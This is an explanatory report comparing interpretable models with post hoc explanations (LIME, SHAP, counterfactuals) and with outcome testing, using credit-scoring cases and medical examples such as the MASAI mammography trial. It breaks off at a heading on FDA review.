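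In its 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Chen and colleagues submitted an additive model instead and won the FICO Recognition Award. The data covered about 10,000 applications for credit lines secured on homes, with 23 inputs each. The models had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The researchers split the data into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. XGBoost, the main competitor, combines many decision trees.

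| Model | Correct predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model with monotonic constraints | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression, inputs split into bands | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost, inputs split into bands | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| XGBoost, original inputs | 70.9% | 0.782 |

The additive model's lead over XGBoost on banded inputs is much smaller than the variation between test rounds, so the two performed about equally well. Splitting the inputs into bands raised XGBoost's AUC by 0.018, three times the gap between the two models. This fits Rudin's view that preparing the data well often matters more than the type of model. However, 10,000 applications is a small dataset for a complex model, and about half of these borrowers got into difficulty, far more than in most loan portfolios.

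A mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die had found a much larger gap in performance. According to course slides by Verma and Gill, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. The team still chose logistic regression. A separate rule-based model had learned from the data that asthma lowered the risk of death. Asthma patients did die less often, but probably because doctors treated them sooner and more aggressively. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. The team could correct the logistic model by changing one weight, but had no comparable way to repair the network.

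In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem with an additive model that included pairs of inputs. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account of the work, the model also showed a lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The newer additive models appear to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems, according to the same account. If so, most of the accuracy gap in the 1990s came from using logistic regression, and a better readable model could have closed it. The case also shows a weakness in accuracy tests. The asthma pattern held in the hospital's records, so a model that used it would have scored better on a test drawn from those records.

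Bank of Spain economists Alonso and Carbó (2021), in *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default*, used data from a major Spanish bank and found that complex methods such as XGBoost and deep learning outperformed traditional ones. They put the gain in classification power at up to 20%, as quoted in Central Banking's *Paper offers method for evaluating machine learning models*. But the traditional models they compared were logistic regression and a close relative, so the result is little evidence about modern additive models. The US research organisation FinRegLab and Stanford researchers also compared credit models of different complexity in a 2022 study, but mainly to test commercial tools for explaining them.

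### Recent comparisons on tables

Larger comparisons have mostly supported Rudin on tabular data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample, 442,067 respondents to a US health survey. They trained ten models to identify people who had already had a heart attack, and every model reached an AUC of about 0.89. They then removed two inputs that partly revealed the answer, a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan. Every model lost about 0.05, leaving all ten between 0.8395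 and 0.8440. An additive model scored 0.8430 and plain logistic regression 0.8405. The best model, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, scored 0.8440. It took more than 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, while the additive model took a tenth of a second.

The additive model also made it easier to study a difference in accuracy between men and women. At the chosen threshold it detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's, and XGBoost had almost the same gap. The researchers could see that sex affected the additive model's result through its combinations with age, general health and smoking. By editing those terms and adjusting the starting values for each sex, they cut the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to about one. Separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, including for XGBoost, so fixing the gap did not require an interpretable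 model, although having one helped to diagnose it.

Public leaderboards are less favorable to simple models. Neural networks and combinations of decision trees led *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for predictions from tables. By November 2026, pretrained networks had taken the lead. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) rates the best of them at almost 2,000 on a scale where a standard XGBoost model has 1,000. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that the newest pretrained networks win about 83% of comparisons on another benchmark.

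These ratings depend on how often a model wins, regardless of the margin, so a top-ranked model may be only slightly more accurate than the others. In the heart attack study, a pretrained network also came first, but it beat the additive model by only 0.001. However, the study did not include the newest networks, whose advantage could be larger.

Interpretable models can also make worse decisions. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested a system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. The system settled 93.5% of cases with interpretable rules, but the average harm from its errors, by the paper's measure, was 9.1% higher than with XGBoost. Most of the increase came from kidneys with only one certification. Where two separate certifications supported a decision, the rules added essentially no harm. A hospital might therefore use interpretable rules for the clear cases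 and handle the uncertain ones differently.

Rudin theorizes that the gap is often small because a limited dataset usually allows many models that predict about equally well, and a large collection of good models probably includes a simple one. Finding it can take work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. In classification tasks, such as predicting whether a borrower will default, no method was consistently best, and methods that searched for especially compact models took longer to train. So a lender that finds one simple model inaccurate has not shown that it needs a complex one.

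A complex model can also help people build an interpretable one. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) used a post hoc method on an XGBoost model to pick out the most useful inputs, then trained interpretable models on just 10 of them, 88.5% fewer than before. On data from the US lending platform Lending Club, these models performed about as well as the original.

### What constraints cost lenders

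Banks that want to keep XGBoost can add monotonic constraints. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) trained and tested constrained and unconstrained models on the same five credit datasets. The constraints reduced AUC by between almost zero and about 2.9%. The loss was typically below 0.2% on large datasets and highest, around 2–3%, on smaller datasets where the constraints covered many inputs.

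Researchers from the Bank of Spain and two Madrid universities trained XGBoost on Lending Club data with and without constraints to study who gains and who loses (Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues, 2025, *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*). Two of the researchers, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, report in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* that the constrained model was slightly less accurate, with a difference in the second decimal. This seems larger than the loss Koklev found on large datasets, which included a Lending Club sample with only eight inputs.

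The constraints pulled everyone's predicted risk towards the average. Some borrowers the original model rated as safe, often younger people with higher incomes, now looked riskier. Predicted risk fell more for people who later defaulted than for those who repaid, which explains the lost accuracy. The researchers concluded that the constraints would not, in principle, harm access to credit. Even so, a lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk could charge some safe borrowers more.

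### Images and text

The evidence from tables doesn't apply to images and free text. A curve for each pixel in an X-ray would be useless, because the brightness of one pixel, unlike income, has no meaning by itself. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes deep neural networks as generally the best models where data is plentiful, although tree-based models usually beat them on tables.

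Rudin's alternative for images is a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of pictures in its training data. To identify a sparrow, it might match the head, throat and feathers with stored examples and add up the similarities. The network uses these comparisons to calculate its answer, so they are not an explanation added afterwards. She reports that such networks are roughly as accurate as the ones they were built from, though harder to train. A viewer can see which parts the network matched, but not necessarily why it treats them as similar.

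When the input is text, such as a CV, an employer could extract facts like years of experience and put them into a scorecard. But if a language model extracts the facts, people can follow the scoring but not how the model arrived at those facts.

### Where readable models fall short

The same problem affects credit. The outside risk estimate in the prizewinning FICO model summarizes several risk markers. A borrower can see how many points she lost because of it, but not why the estimate was low. OQ was in a similar position in the SCHUFA case, because the lender relied on a score it probably could not explain. An interpretable model fully explains a decision only if people can also understand its inputs.

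Many models that researchers call interpretable are too large to follow. Few people could keep track of a decision tree with 200 conditions, even though every condition is visible. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, asked whether all models in supposedly interpretable classes are equally interpretable, and criticised researchers for relying on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that additive models with paired inputs often learn such irregular patterns that experts can't check them against what they know. Koike's alternative gives each pair a simple, smooth shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and came close to those with unrestricted pairs. Requiring an "additive model" would therefore not be enough to ensure that people could follow it. A regulator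 would also need to limit the model's size or test whether the people who have to check it can do so.

Small gains in accuracy can matter a lot when an organisation makes many decisions. If a lender handles a million applications a year and a complex model's error rate is half a percentage point lower than a simple one's, 5,000 more people get the right decision. Those people may value the right decision more than a readable scorecard. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest for similar reasons that financial regulators may need to accept less explainability in return for better performance, with adequate safeguards.

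Rudin replies that a comparison on a fixed dataset misses the improvements people make once they understand a model. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and starting again. A readable model also makes it easier to catch typing errors and wrong records, which test scores leave out. But these benefits depend on someone looking for the mistakes, and a complex model may still have a real advantage in a particular use. For that reason, Rudin also proposes a weaker rule than a ban, under which organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

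## The case for explaining complex models after the fact

The black box will sometimes do better in the comparison that Rudin proposes, and a bank then has to work out what to tell the people it refuses. Defenders of post hoc explanation would let the bank keep the better model and use a separate method to find the reasons for each output.

The best-known legal proposal of this kind is *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. They described an explanation that companies could give, even if the GDPR did not require one, to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. The insurance supervisors' guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise also accepts complex models with explanation tools if insurers recognise the tools' limits.

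### Why keep the complex model

Even a small gain in accuracy is worth a lot to a large lender, and borrowers can benefit too. If a complex model can predict which applicants with short credit histories will repay, a bank can lend to people it would reject using a scorecard. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) starts from both this potential to widen access to credit and the risk of discrimination.

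Banks report gains of this sort. The European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops in 2025 with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring, mostly with models built from decision trees. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes more accurate risk assessment, more lending and lower default rates, but these are the banks' own accounts, and the banks struggled to quantify the financial benefit. Notes from the SME Finance Forum (2026) mention some studies reporting savings of up to 17–25% in regulatory capital, the money a bank must hold against losses. These comparisons, like Alonso and Carbó's, are only between complex models and traditional ones.

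Large readable models need summarising too. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand at most about seven rules at once, so a bank with a big decision tree has to select and simplify what it tells a customer, much as it would with a neural network.

A bank can explain the same complex model differently to each audience without publishing it. It can tell a rejected applicant one change that would have got her the loan, show the loan officer which inputs lowered the score, and give the validator charts of the model's behaviour across all applicants. The methods below require only running the model on chosen inputs, so the bank can replace the model and keep its explanation procedure.

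That flexibility has a drawback. In *Institutionalizing explainability in credit scoring*, Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) warn that explanation techniques permit several plausible accounts of the same decision, so a lender could pick the one that suits it. They propose a supervised intermediary layer that would turn a confidential model's behaviour into standard disclosures, with one version for consumers and another for supervisors.

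### How widely firms use these methods

Post hoc explanation is already common in finance. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, 81% of firms using AI also used some explainability method. Feature importance, a general ranking of a model's inputs, was the most popular at 72%, followed by the Shapley method described below at 64%. More than half of firms used three or more methods. Gradient boosting, the family of tree-based models that includes XGBoost, made up 32% of all uses. Many firms therefore had models that needed such methods.

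The survey counted firms, so a firm that explains one fraud model to its own engineers counts the same as one that explains every refused loan to the customer. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that most participating banks used the tools to monitor their models, and that the banks had no shared understanding of what explainability means in practice.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a new survey of 196 respondents in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of them used AI, up from 75% in 2024, though the two groups of firms are not directly comparable. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, and 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on adopting such systems. A bank can run LIME on a supplier's model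 if the supplier lets it submit enough test cases, but the result won't reveal what data the supplier trained the model on.

Many bank executives would accept less transparency in exchange for better performance. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports on a survey of 300 bank executives in 31 countries, which the software companies SAS and Microsoft sponsored. Only 18% said their banks had fully operational governance processes for AI models, which makes it less certain that banks will supervise models they cannot interpret.

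### One decision or the whole model

A local explanation concerns one output, such as a single refused loan. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general.

A bank can rank a model's inputs by their overall importance by shuffling one column at a time, such as income, so that each applicant gets somebody else's value, and measuring how much accuracy falls. It can also draw a partial dependence plot, which shows how the average prediction changes as income rises. But if higher income raises the prediction for half the applicants and lowers it equally for the others, the average curve is flat and income looks irrelevant. Drawing a separate curve for each applicant shows the difference, though a few thousand curves on one chart are hard to read.

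Banks can also combine local results into a global one, for instance by averaging the absolute value of income's share across all applicants. De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso went further, using Shapley regressions to apply ordinary significance tests to the inputs' contributions. The inputs that mattered most to their credit models were also the most statistically significant, with and without constraints on the model. This supports the general ranking of inputs, but an applicant could still receive a misleading letter even if the ranking satisfied a validator.

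To compare the local methods, suppose the bank has replaced its scorecard with a complex model that uses only income and credit utilisation. The applicant earns €48,000 a year, which is above average, and uses 85% of her credit limit. The model predicts a 0.50 probability that she will repay, and the bank requires at least 0.60.

### LIME

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. It imitates the complex model with a simple one, but only in the neighbourhood of a single case. The bank would proceed as follows:

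1. Make several thousand copies of her application and randomly change the income and utilisation in each.
2. Run the complex model on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by how close it is to her real application.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few inputs, to the complex model's predictions, so that the closest copies count most.
5. Read each input's effect from the simple model.

In step 4, the computer looks for the simple model g that minimises

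Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is a copy, f(z) is the complex model's prediction for it and w(z) is its weight. A common choice is w(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the real application and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Suppose the bank measures distance in units of 20 percentage points of utilisation and €10,000 of income, and sets σ to 1. A copy with 80% utilisation and an income of €47,000 then gets a weight of about 0.93, while one with 30% utilisation and an income of €70,000 gets a weight of almost zero.

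Suppose the fitted line rises by 0.04 for each ten-point drop in card utilisation and falls by 0.05 for each extra €10,000 of income. The income result looks odd, but the model may have learned that people with high incomes and nearly exhausted cards owe larger sums. A wider neighbourhood would include more people with low card use, for whom higher income helps, so the income effect could become positive. The bank chooses the width, and no single value is correct.

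The line is also a poor guide to large changes. Its slope implies that cutting utilisation by 25 points to 60% would bring her score to 0.60, but the complex model might give her 0.58 at that level, and she would be refused again.

### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee presented in 2017, divides the gap between a person's prediction and a baseline among the inputs. It uses a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. The share of input i is

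φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set, and n is the total number of inputs. The value v(S) is the average prediction when the bank knows only the inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in this average when the bank also learns input i. The first bracket weights each change so that the sum is the average change over all the orders in which the bank could learn the inputs.

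To calculate v for income alone, the bank keeps the applicant's €48,000, borrows utilisation figures from a reference group of other applicants, runs the model on each combination and averages the results. Suppose it gets these values:

| What the bank knows | Average predicted repayment |
|---|---|
| Neither input (the baseline) | 0.70 |
| Income only | 0.74 |
| Utilisation only | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.50 |

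With two inputs there are only two orders:

| Order | Change from income | Change from utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.74 − 0.70 = +0.04 | 0.50 − 0.74 = −0.24 |
| Utilisation first | 0.50 − 0.58 = −0.08 | 0.58 − 0.70 = −0.12 |
| Average | −0.02 | −0.18 |

The two shares add up to −0.20, the gap between 0.70 and 0.50. Income gets a negative share although it raised the prediction by itself. If the inputs had acted separately, the prediction would have been 0.70 + 0.04 − 0.12 = 0.62, and she would have got the loan. Together, they lower the prediction by a further 0.12. SHAP splits this reduction equally between the two inputs, so income's share is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02.

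The borrower earns more than average, and at her level of card use the model may rate her even lower after a pay rise. But if she reads that her income lowered her score, she will probably conclude that she earns too little. She might also think that bringing her card use down to normal would recover only 0.18. The typical gain would be 0.24, because the average prediction with her income and other applicants' card use is 0.74.

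The bank could make the explanation worse by converting the shares to percentages. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give sample wording from the insurance supervisors in which driving history has a 40% impact on a premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. In the loan example, the percentages would be 90% for utilisation and 10% for income, which drops the plus and minus signs and hides the role of the combination of the two factors.

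The shares also depend on the baseline. Suppose the bank compares her with approved applicants instead of all applicants, and the four values become 0.80, 0.78, 0.56 and 0.50. Income's share doubles to −0.04 and utilisation's grows to −0.26, though neither the model nor her file has changed. Approved applicants are a suitable baseline for explaining why she was not approved, but a validator may prefer all applicants.

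The bank must also decide how to fill in the missing values. If it draws them at random, it may test combinations that hardly exist, such as a very low income with a huge mortgage. If it draws them from people who resemble the applicant, an input the model never uses can receive a share because it is correlated with one the model does use. The method also requires a lot of computation. The 23 inputs in the FICO dataset form more than eight million sets, so software relies on shortcuts for tree-based models or on approximations.

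Rudin objects that a second model built to explain the first must be wrong somewhere. This applies to LIME, which fits a second model. Exact SHAP values are calculated from the complex model's own predictions, so they are correct as averages, but readers may not interpret them as averages.

### Counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell treat finding a counterfactual explanation as a minimisation problem. For an applicant x, the computer looks for an altered application x′ that minimises

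λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises predictions that are far from the target y′, here 0.60. The second penalises large changes to the application. The computer starts with a small λ and raises it until the prediction is close enough to the target. The suggested distance d is the sum of the changes in all the inputs, each divided by that input's median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the middle value among applicants). This puts euros and percentages on a common scale and tends to favour changing a few inputs over changing many slightly.

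Suppose the typical distances are again 20 points of utilisation and €10,000 of income. The computer finds that the woman would qualify with 55% utilisation, a distance of 30 / 20 = 1.5, or with an income of €34,000, a distance of 14,000 / 10,000 = 1.4. The second change is smaller, so without further limits the bank would advise her to take a pay cut.

Lenders therefore have to restrict the search to changes a person can make. They can hold age constant, allow income only to rise and rule out impossible combinations. With those limits, the search returns the 55% figure. The bank should still investigate the discarded result, because it exposes a pattern that a monotonic constraint on income would have prevented. Some programs, such as DiCE, return several different counterfactuals, so an applicant who cannot pay down her cards may find another option.

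Changing one input can alter others. If an applicant pays off her credit cards from her savings, a model that also counts savings may lower her score. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old applicant whose bank advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She gets a pay rise, saves $5,000 a year and reapplies at 34. The bank tested the higher balance only for someone aged 32, and a complex model may treat a 34-year-old differently. The model may even reject an applicant with more than $14,000, because the explanation method doesn't guarantee that a higher balance is better.

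The original statement is still true of the application the bank assessed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals may suit ordinary consumers better than technical explanations.

### Three notices for one applicant

Using LIME, the bank could write:

> "We refused your application because our model predicted too low a chance of repayment. For applications close to yours, the prediction falls as people use more of their credit limit. It also falls somewhat as income rises. These patterns may not hold for larger changes."

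A notice that uses SHAP could read:

> "Our model estimated your chance of repaying at 50%, compared with an average of 70% for all applicants. Most of the difference comes from your use of 85% of your credit limit. The rest comes from how the model combines your income with your card use, but this does not mean your income is too low."

The counterfactual makes the shortest letter:

> "We refused your application because you use 85% of your credit limit. If you had used 55% and everything else had been the same, we would have approved it. This does not guarantee approval if you apply again."

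SHAP produces only the −0.02, not the last sentence of the SHAP notice. Someone at the bank has to look at the other values and see that the number alone would mislead her.

| Legal question | LIME | SHAP | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of her data counted against her? | Partly, for cases close to hers | Yes, relative to a baseline | Only the data in the suggested change |
| What different data would have changed the result? | No | No | Yes |
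| What role did the system play in the bank's procedure? | No | No | No |
| Was the bank allowed to use those data? | No | No | No |

The first two questions come from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The counterfactual comes closest to the kind of answer the CJEU said might be enough, but the letter leaves out income, so a cautious lender would add a short account of the main factors.

Article 86 of the AI Act requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision, so the bank has to describe its own procedure, including whether the loan officer could overrule the score and whether she considered doing so. Credit and discrimination laws determine whether the bank may use a particular input. SHAP can show that a postcode lowered one applicant's score, but a supervisor has to compare results across many applicants to find out whether the model disadvantages an ethnic group.

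Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, sort the Act's explanation duties by who receives the information, whether it concerns one output or the whole system, and whether it is due before or after the decision. They then rate explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness. Exact SHAP values score 5 both for including only inputs that matter and for leaving none of them out, while LIME scores 2 on both. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, made by revising drafts from ChatGPT, and only rank the methods against one another. Results are less favourable in experiments that test whether such explanations are stable and whether companies can manipulate them.

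None of the three methods can detect a false entry in the file. If a card company reported the woman's limit as €2,000 when it was €5,000, the model would have used the wrong utilisation rate, and every explanation would repeat the mistake. All three notices at least mention her card use, so she knows which entry to check.

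## The case for testing instead of explaining, with medicine as the main example

A hospital can find out whether an AI system detects more cancers than its radiologists do without knowing how it does so. The hospital follows thousands of patients and counts the cancers found and missed. People who favor testing over explanation would hold hospitals and manufacturers accountable through these counts and through supervision of systems in use. Most of their examples come from medicine, where doctors have long prescribed treatments that nobody could explain.

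### Aspirin and lithium

The philosopher Alex John London set out the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and they still give lithium to people with bipolar disorder although nobody is sure why it works. London writes that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine" (quoted in *The Deception of Certainty*, a reply to him). A doctor's own judgement can be just as hard to inspect, because she draws on experience she cannot fully put into words.

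London adds that medical explanations have often turned out to be false. For example, cardiologists in the 1980s knew that people with extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and that certain drugs suppressed those beats. Doctors could therefore explain why the drugs should save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo. Within about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

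A readable model can mislead in the same way if a doctor mistakes its correlations for causes. Someone who saw the pneumonia model's weight for asthma might have concluded that asthma protects the lungs. According to *Diffused responsibility*, a paper on who answers for AI-assisted treatment, London therefore wants models to be proven accurate and reliable before anyone demands that they be explainable.

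### Why an explanation cannot vouch for one case

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued more narrowly that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor or patient that a particular output is correct.

One of their examples is a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. A model labels a chest X-ray as showing pneumonia, and the map highlights part of one lung. The radiologist can't tell from the map which feature in that area the model responded to. This could be the cloudy patch that a radiologist would look for, the outline of the heart, or a texture that the X-ray machine produced. She has to guess, and people tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have used themselves.

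Wrong outputs can also come with sensible-looking maps. Suppose a model is right about 90% of patients, and that its heat map looks plausible for 95% of its correct outputs and 80% of its wrong ones. The chance that an output is correct, given a plausible map, is

(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80) ≈ 0.914

The radiologist was 90% sure and should now be about 91% sure. If the map makes her feel certain, she is worse off than before. In practice she doesn't know the two percentages, because hospitals rarely measure how often wrong outputs come with convincing maps.

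Ghassemi and her colleagues still see a use for explanations in developing and auditing models, where engineers look for patterns across many cases. But for reassurance that a system is safe, they recommend testing it thoroughly, both on data like its training data and on data from elsewhere.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* replies that an explanation can be useful without exactly reproducing a model's reasoning. It can help doctors learn how a system tends to behave and justify decisions they make with its help. That is a weaker benefit than assuring them that a particular output is correct, so both papers could be right. Whether doctors make better decisions with explanations is a question for experiments, which a later section covers.

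### A trial with 105,934 women

Breast cancer screening provides the best evidence so far of what testing can establish. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that compared this routine with using AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram.

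The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to the two routines and left 19 out of the analysis. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

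The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The radiologists overlooked some of these cancers, and others grew later. In the table, sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists cleared.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
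|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% less reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The observed rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, a difference of 11 women out of more than 100,000. With numbers this small, the true rate under AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result does not establish that AI cut interval cancers, as several news reports claimed it had. The researchers tested whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior, meaning no worse by more than an agreed margin of 20%, and found that it was. The gain in sensitivity is better supported, since chance alone would produce a difference that large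 only about 3% of the time.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused illness. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports 16% fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group. This suggests that some of the earlier diagnoses mattered, though this difference also rests on small numbers. The trial did not compare deaths.

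The trial obtained these results without anyone having to explain the AI's scores, and they are more useful to a screening programme than heat maps would be. However, a radiologist read every mammogram and could see the marked areas, so the trial tested the whole routine rather than unexplained AI on its own. The results don't show how much of the effect came from the scores and how much from the marks.

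The trial's results also reveal little about any one woman. Suppose the system scored the mammogram of one of the 82 women as a 3, one radiologist cleared it, and she found a lump fourteen months later. The results don't show whether the cancer was visible in the image, whether the low score made the radiologist less careful, or whether a second radiologist would have caught it. Someone has to go back to her images to find out. The specificity of 98.5% means that radiologists called back nearly 800 women in the AI group who did not have cancer, and none of them could learn from the trial which feature of her image led to the recall.

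### Averages, new hospitals and new versions

A treatment that helps most patients but harms a minority can still look good on average. If AI finds 20 cancers that two radiologists would miss and misses 10 that they would find, it finds 10 more overall, but the 10 women whose cancers it missed are not among the 20 it helped. Researchers can check whether a group does worse only if they recorded the characteristic that defines it. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density, according to the medical reference service epocrates, but women and their mammograms also differ in many ways that this comparison leaves out.

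The comparison with drugs is weakest when a system moves to a new place. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, but a model's accuracy can depend on the scanner, the local patients and how staff enter the data. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

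Researchers discovered by testing that Epic's model, which critics often cite as a black box that failed, missed two thirds of cases. A nurse could hardly have learned this from a list of the inputs behind each alert. The episode is a reason for each hospital to run its own tests rather than rely on the seller's.

Software can also change before a trial's results appear. MASAI enrolled women in 2021 and 2022 and used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, but its final results didn't appear until January 2026. At that time, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported results. A drug company can't alter a pill during a trial and keep its approval, but software companies often release new versions. A hospital that buys a newer version has good reason to expect similar results, though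 no trial has confirmed them.

The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk is the hardest objection for London to answer. A trial would have revealed the danger, but only after the hospital had sent some asthma patients home. The doctors who read the model's rule saw the problem before anyone was harmed. Testing a model and reading its rules therefore catch different mistakes. When a model decides who goes without treatment, it is safer to do both if its rules can be read.

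### Questions, consent and responsibility

*AI in Cardiac Imaging* accepts that the human brain is a kind of black box and that people often make up reasons for their decisions afterwards, but points out that a patient can question a doctor about the parts that matter to him. An AI system's score of 8 out of 10 doesn't allow that, though the patient can still question the doctor who uses the score, as long as she knows enough about the system to answer.

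Patients can consent to a treatment without knowing how it works. They agree to take lithium because their doctors can tell them what it is for, how often it helps and what can go wrong. A doctor can give the same information about a well-tested AI system. To do so, she needs to know about the tests, which requires transparency rather than explainability.

Responsibility is harder to settle. Suppose a system recommends against surgery, but the surgeon disagrees and knows that a metal implant has left an artefact on the patient's scan. She needs to know whether the system mistook the artefact for disease. An accuracy figure of 94% does not help her, because it covers all patients and she has a specific reason to doubt this recommendation. If she follows the system and the patient dies, she will have to defend a decision whose grounds she never saw, but if she overrules it and is wrong, she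 will have to explain why she ignored a system that is usually right. *Diffused responsibility* discusses a similar case, a "digital tumour board" that advises on cancer treatment, and notes that on London's view the board's reasoning might not matter to doctors or patients as long as the board is accurate and well embedded in clinical work.

Testing also requires a known right answer. A biopsy or a later diagnosis shows whether a mammogram was read correctly, but no later fact proves that one patient deserved the last intensive-care bed more than another. *"Just" accuracy?* therefore argues that fair procedure requires explainability when AI helps allocate scarce medical resources. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* makes a related point about ending treatment. Families often dispute these decisions because nobody has made clear whether the doctors expect the treatment to fail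 or the hospital wants to save resources, and a more accurate survival forecast does not tell them which.

Members of the public seem more willing to give up explanations in medicine than elsewhere. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in England that considered stroke diagnosis, kidney transplants, recruitment and criminal justice. The jurors generally preferred accuracy in the medical cases and valued explanations at least as much as accuracy in the others. Two small juries can't represent all patients, but their answers suggest that London's argument may not apply as easily to loan refusals. A later section discusses the argument as it applies to banks.

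### How the FDA reviews AI devices

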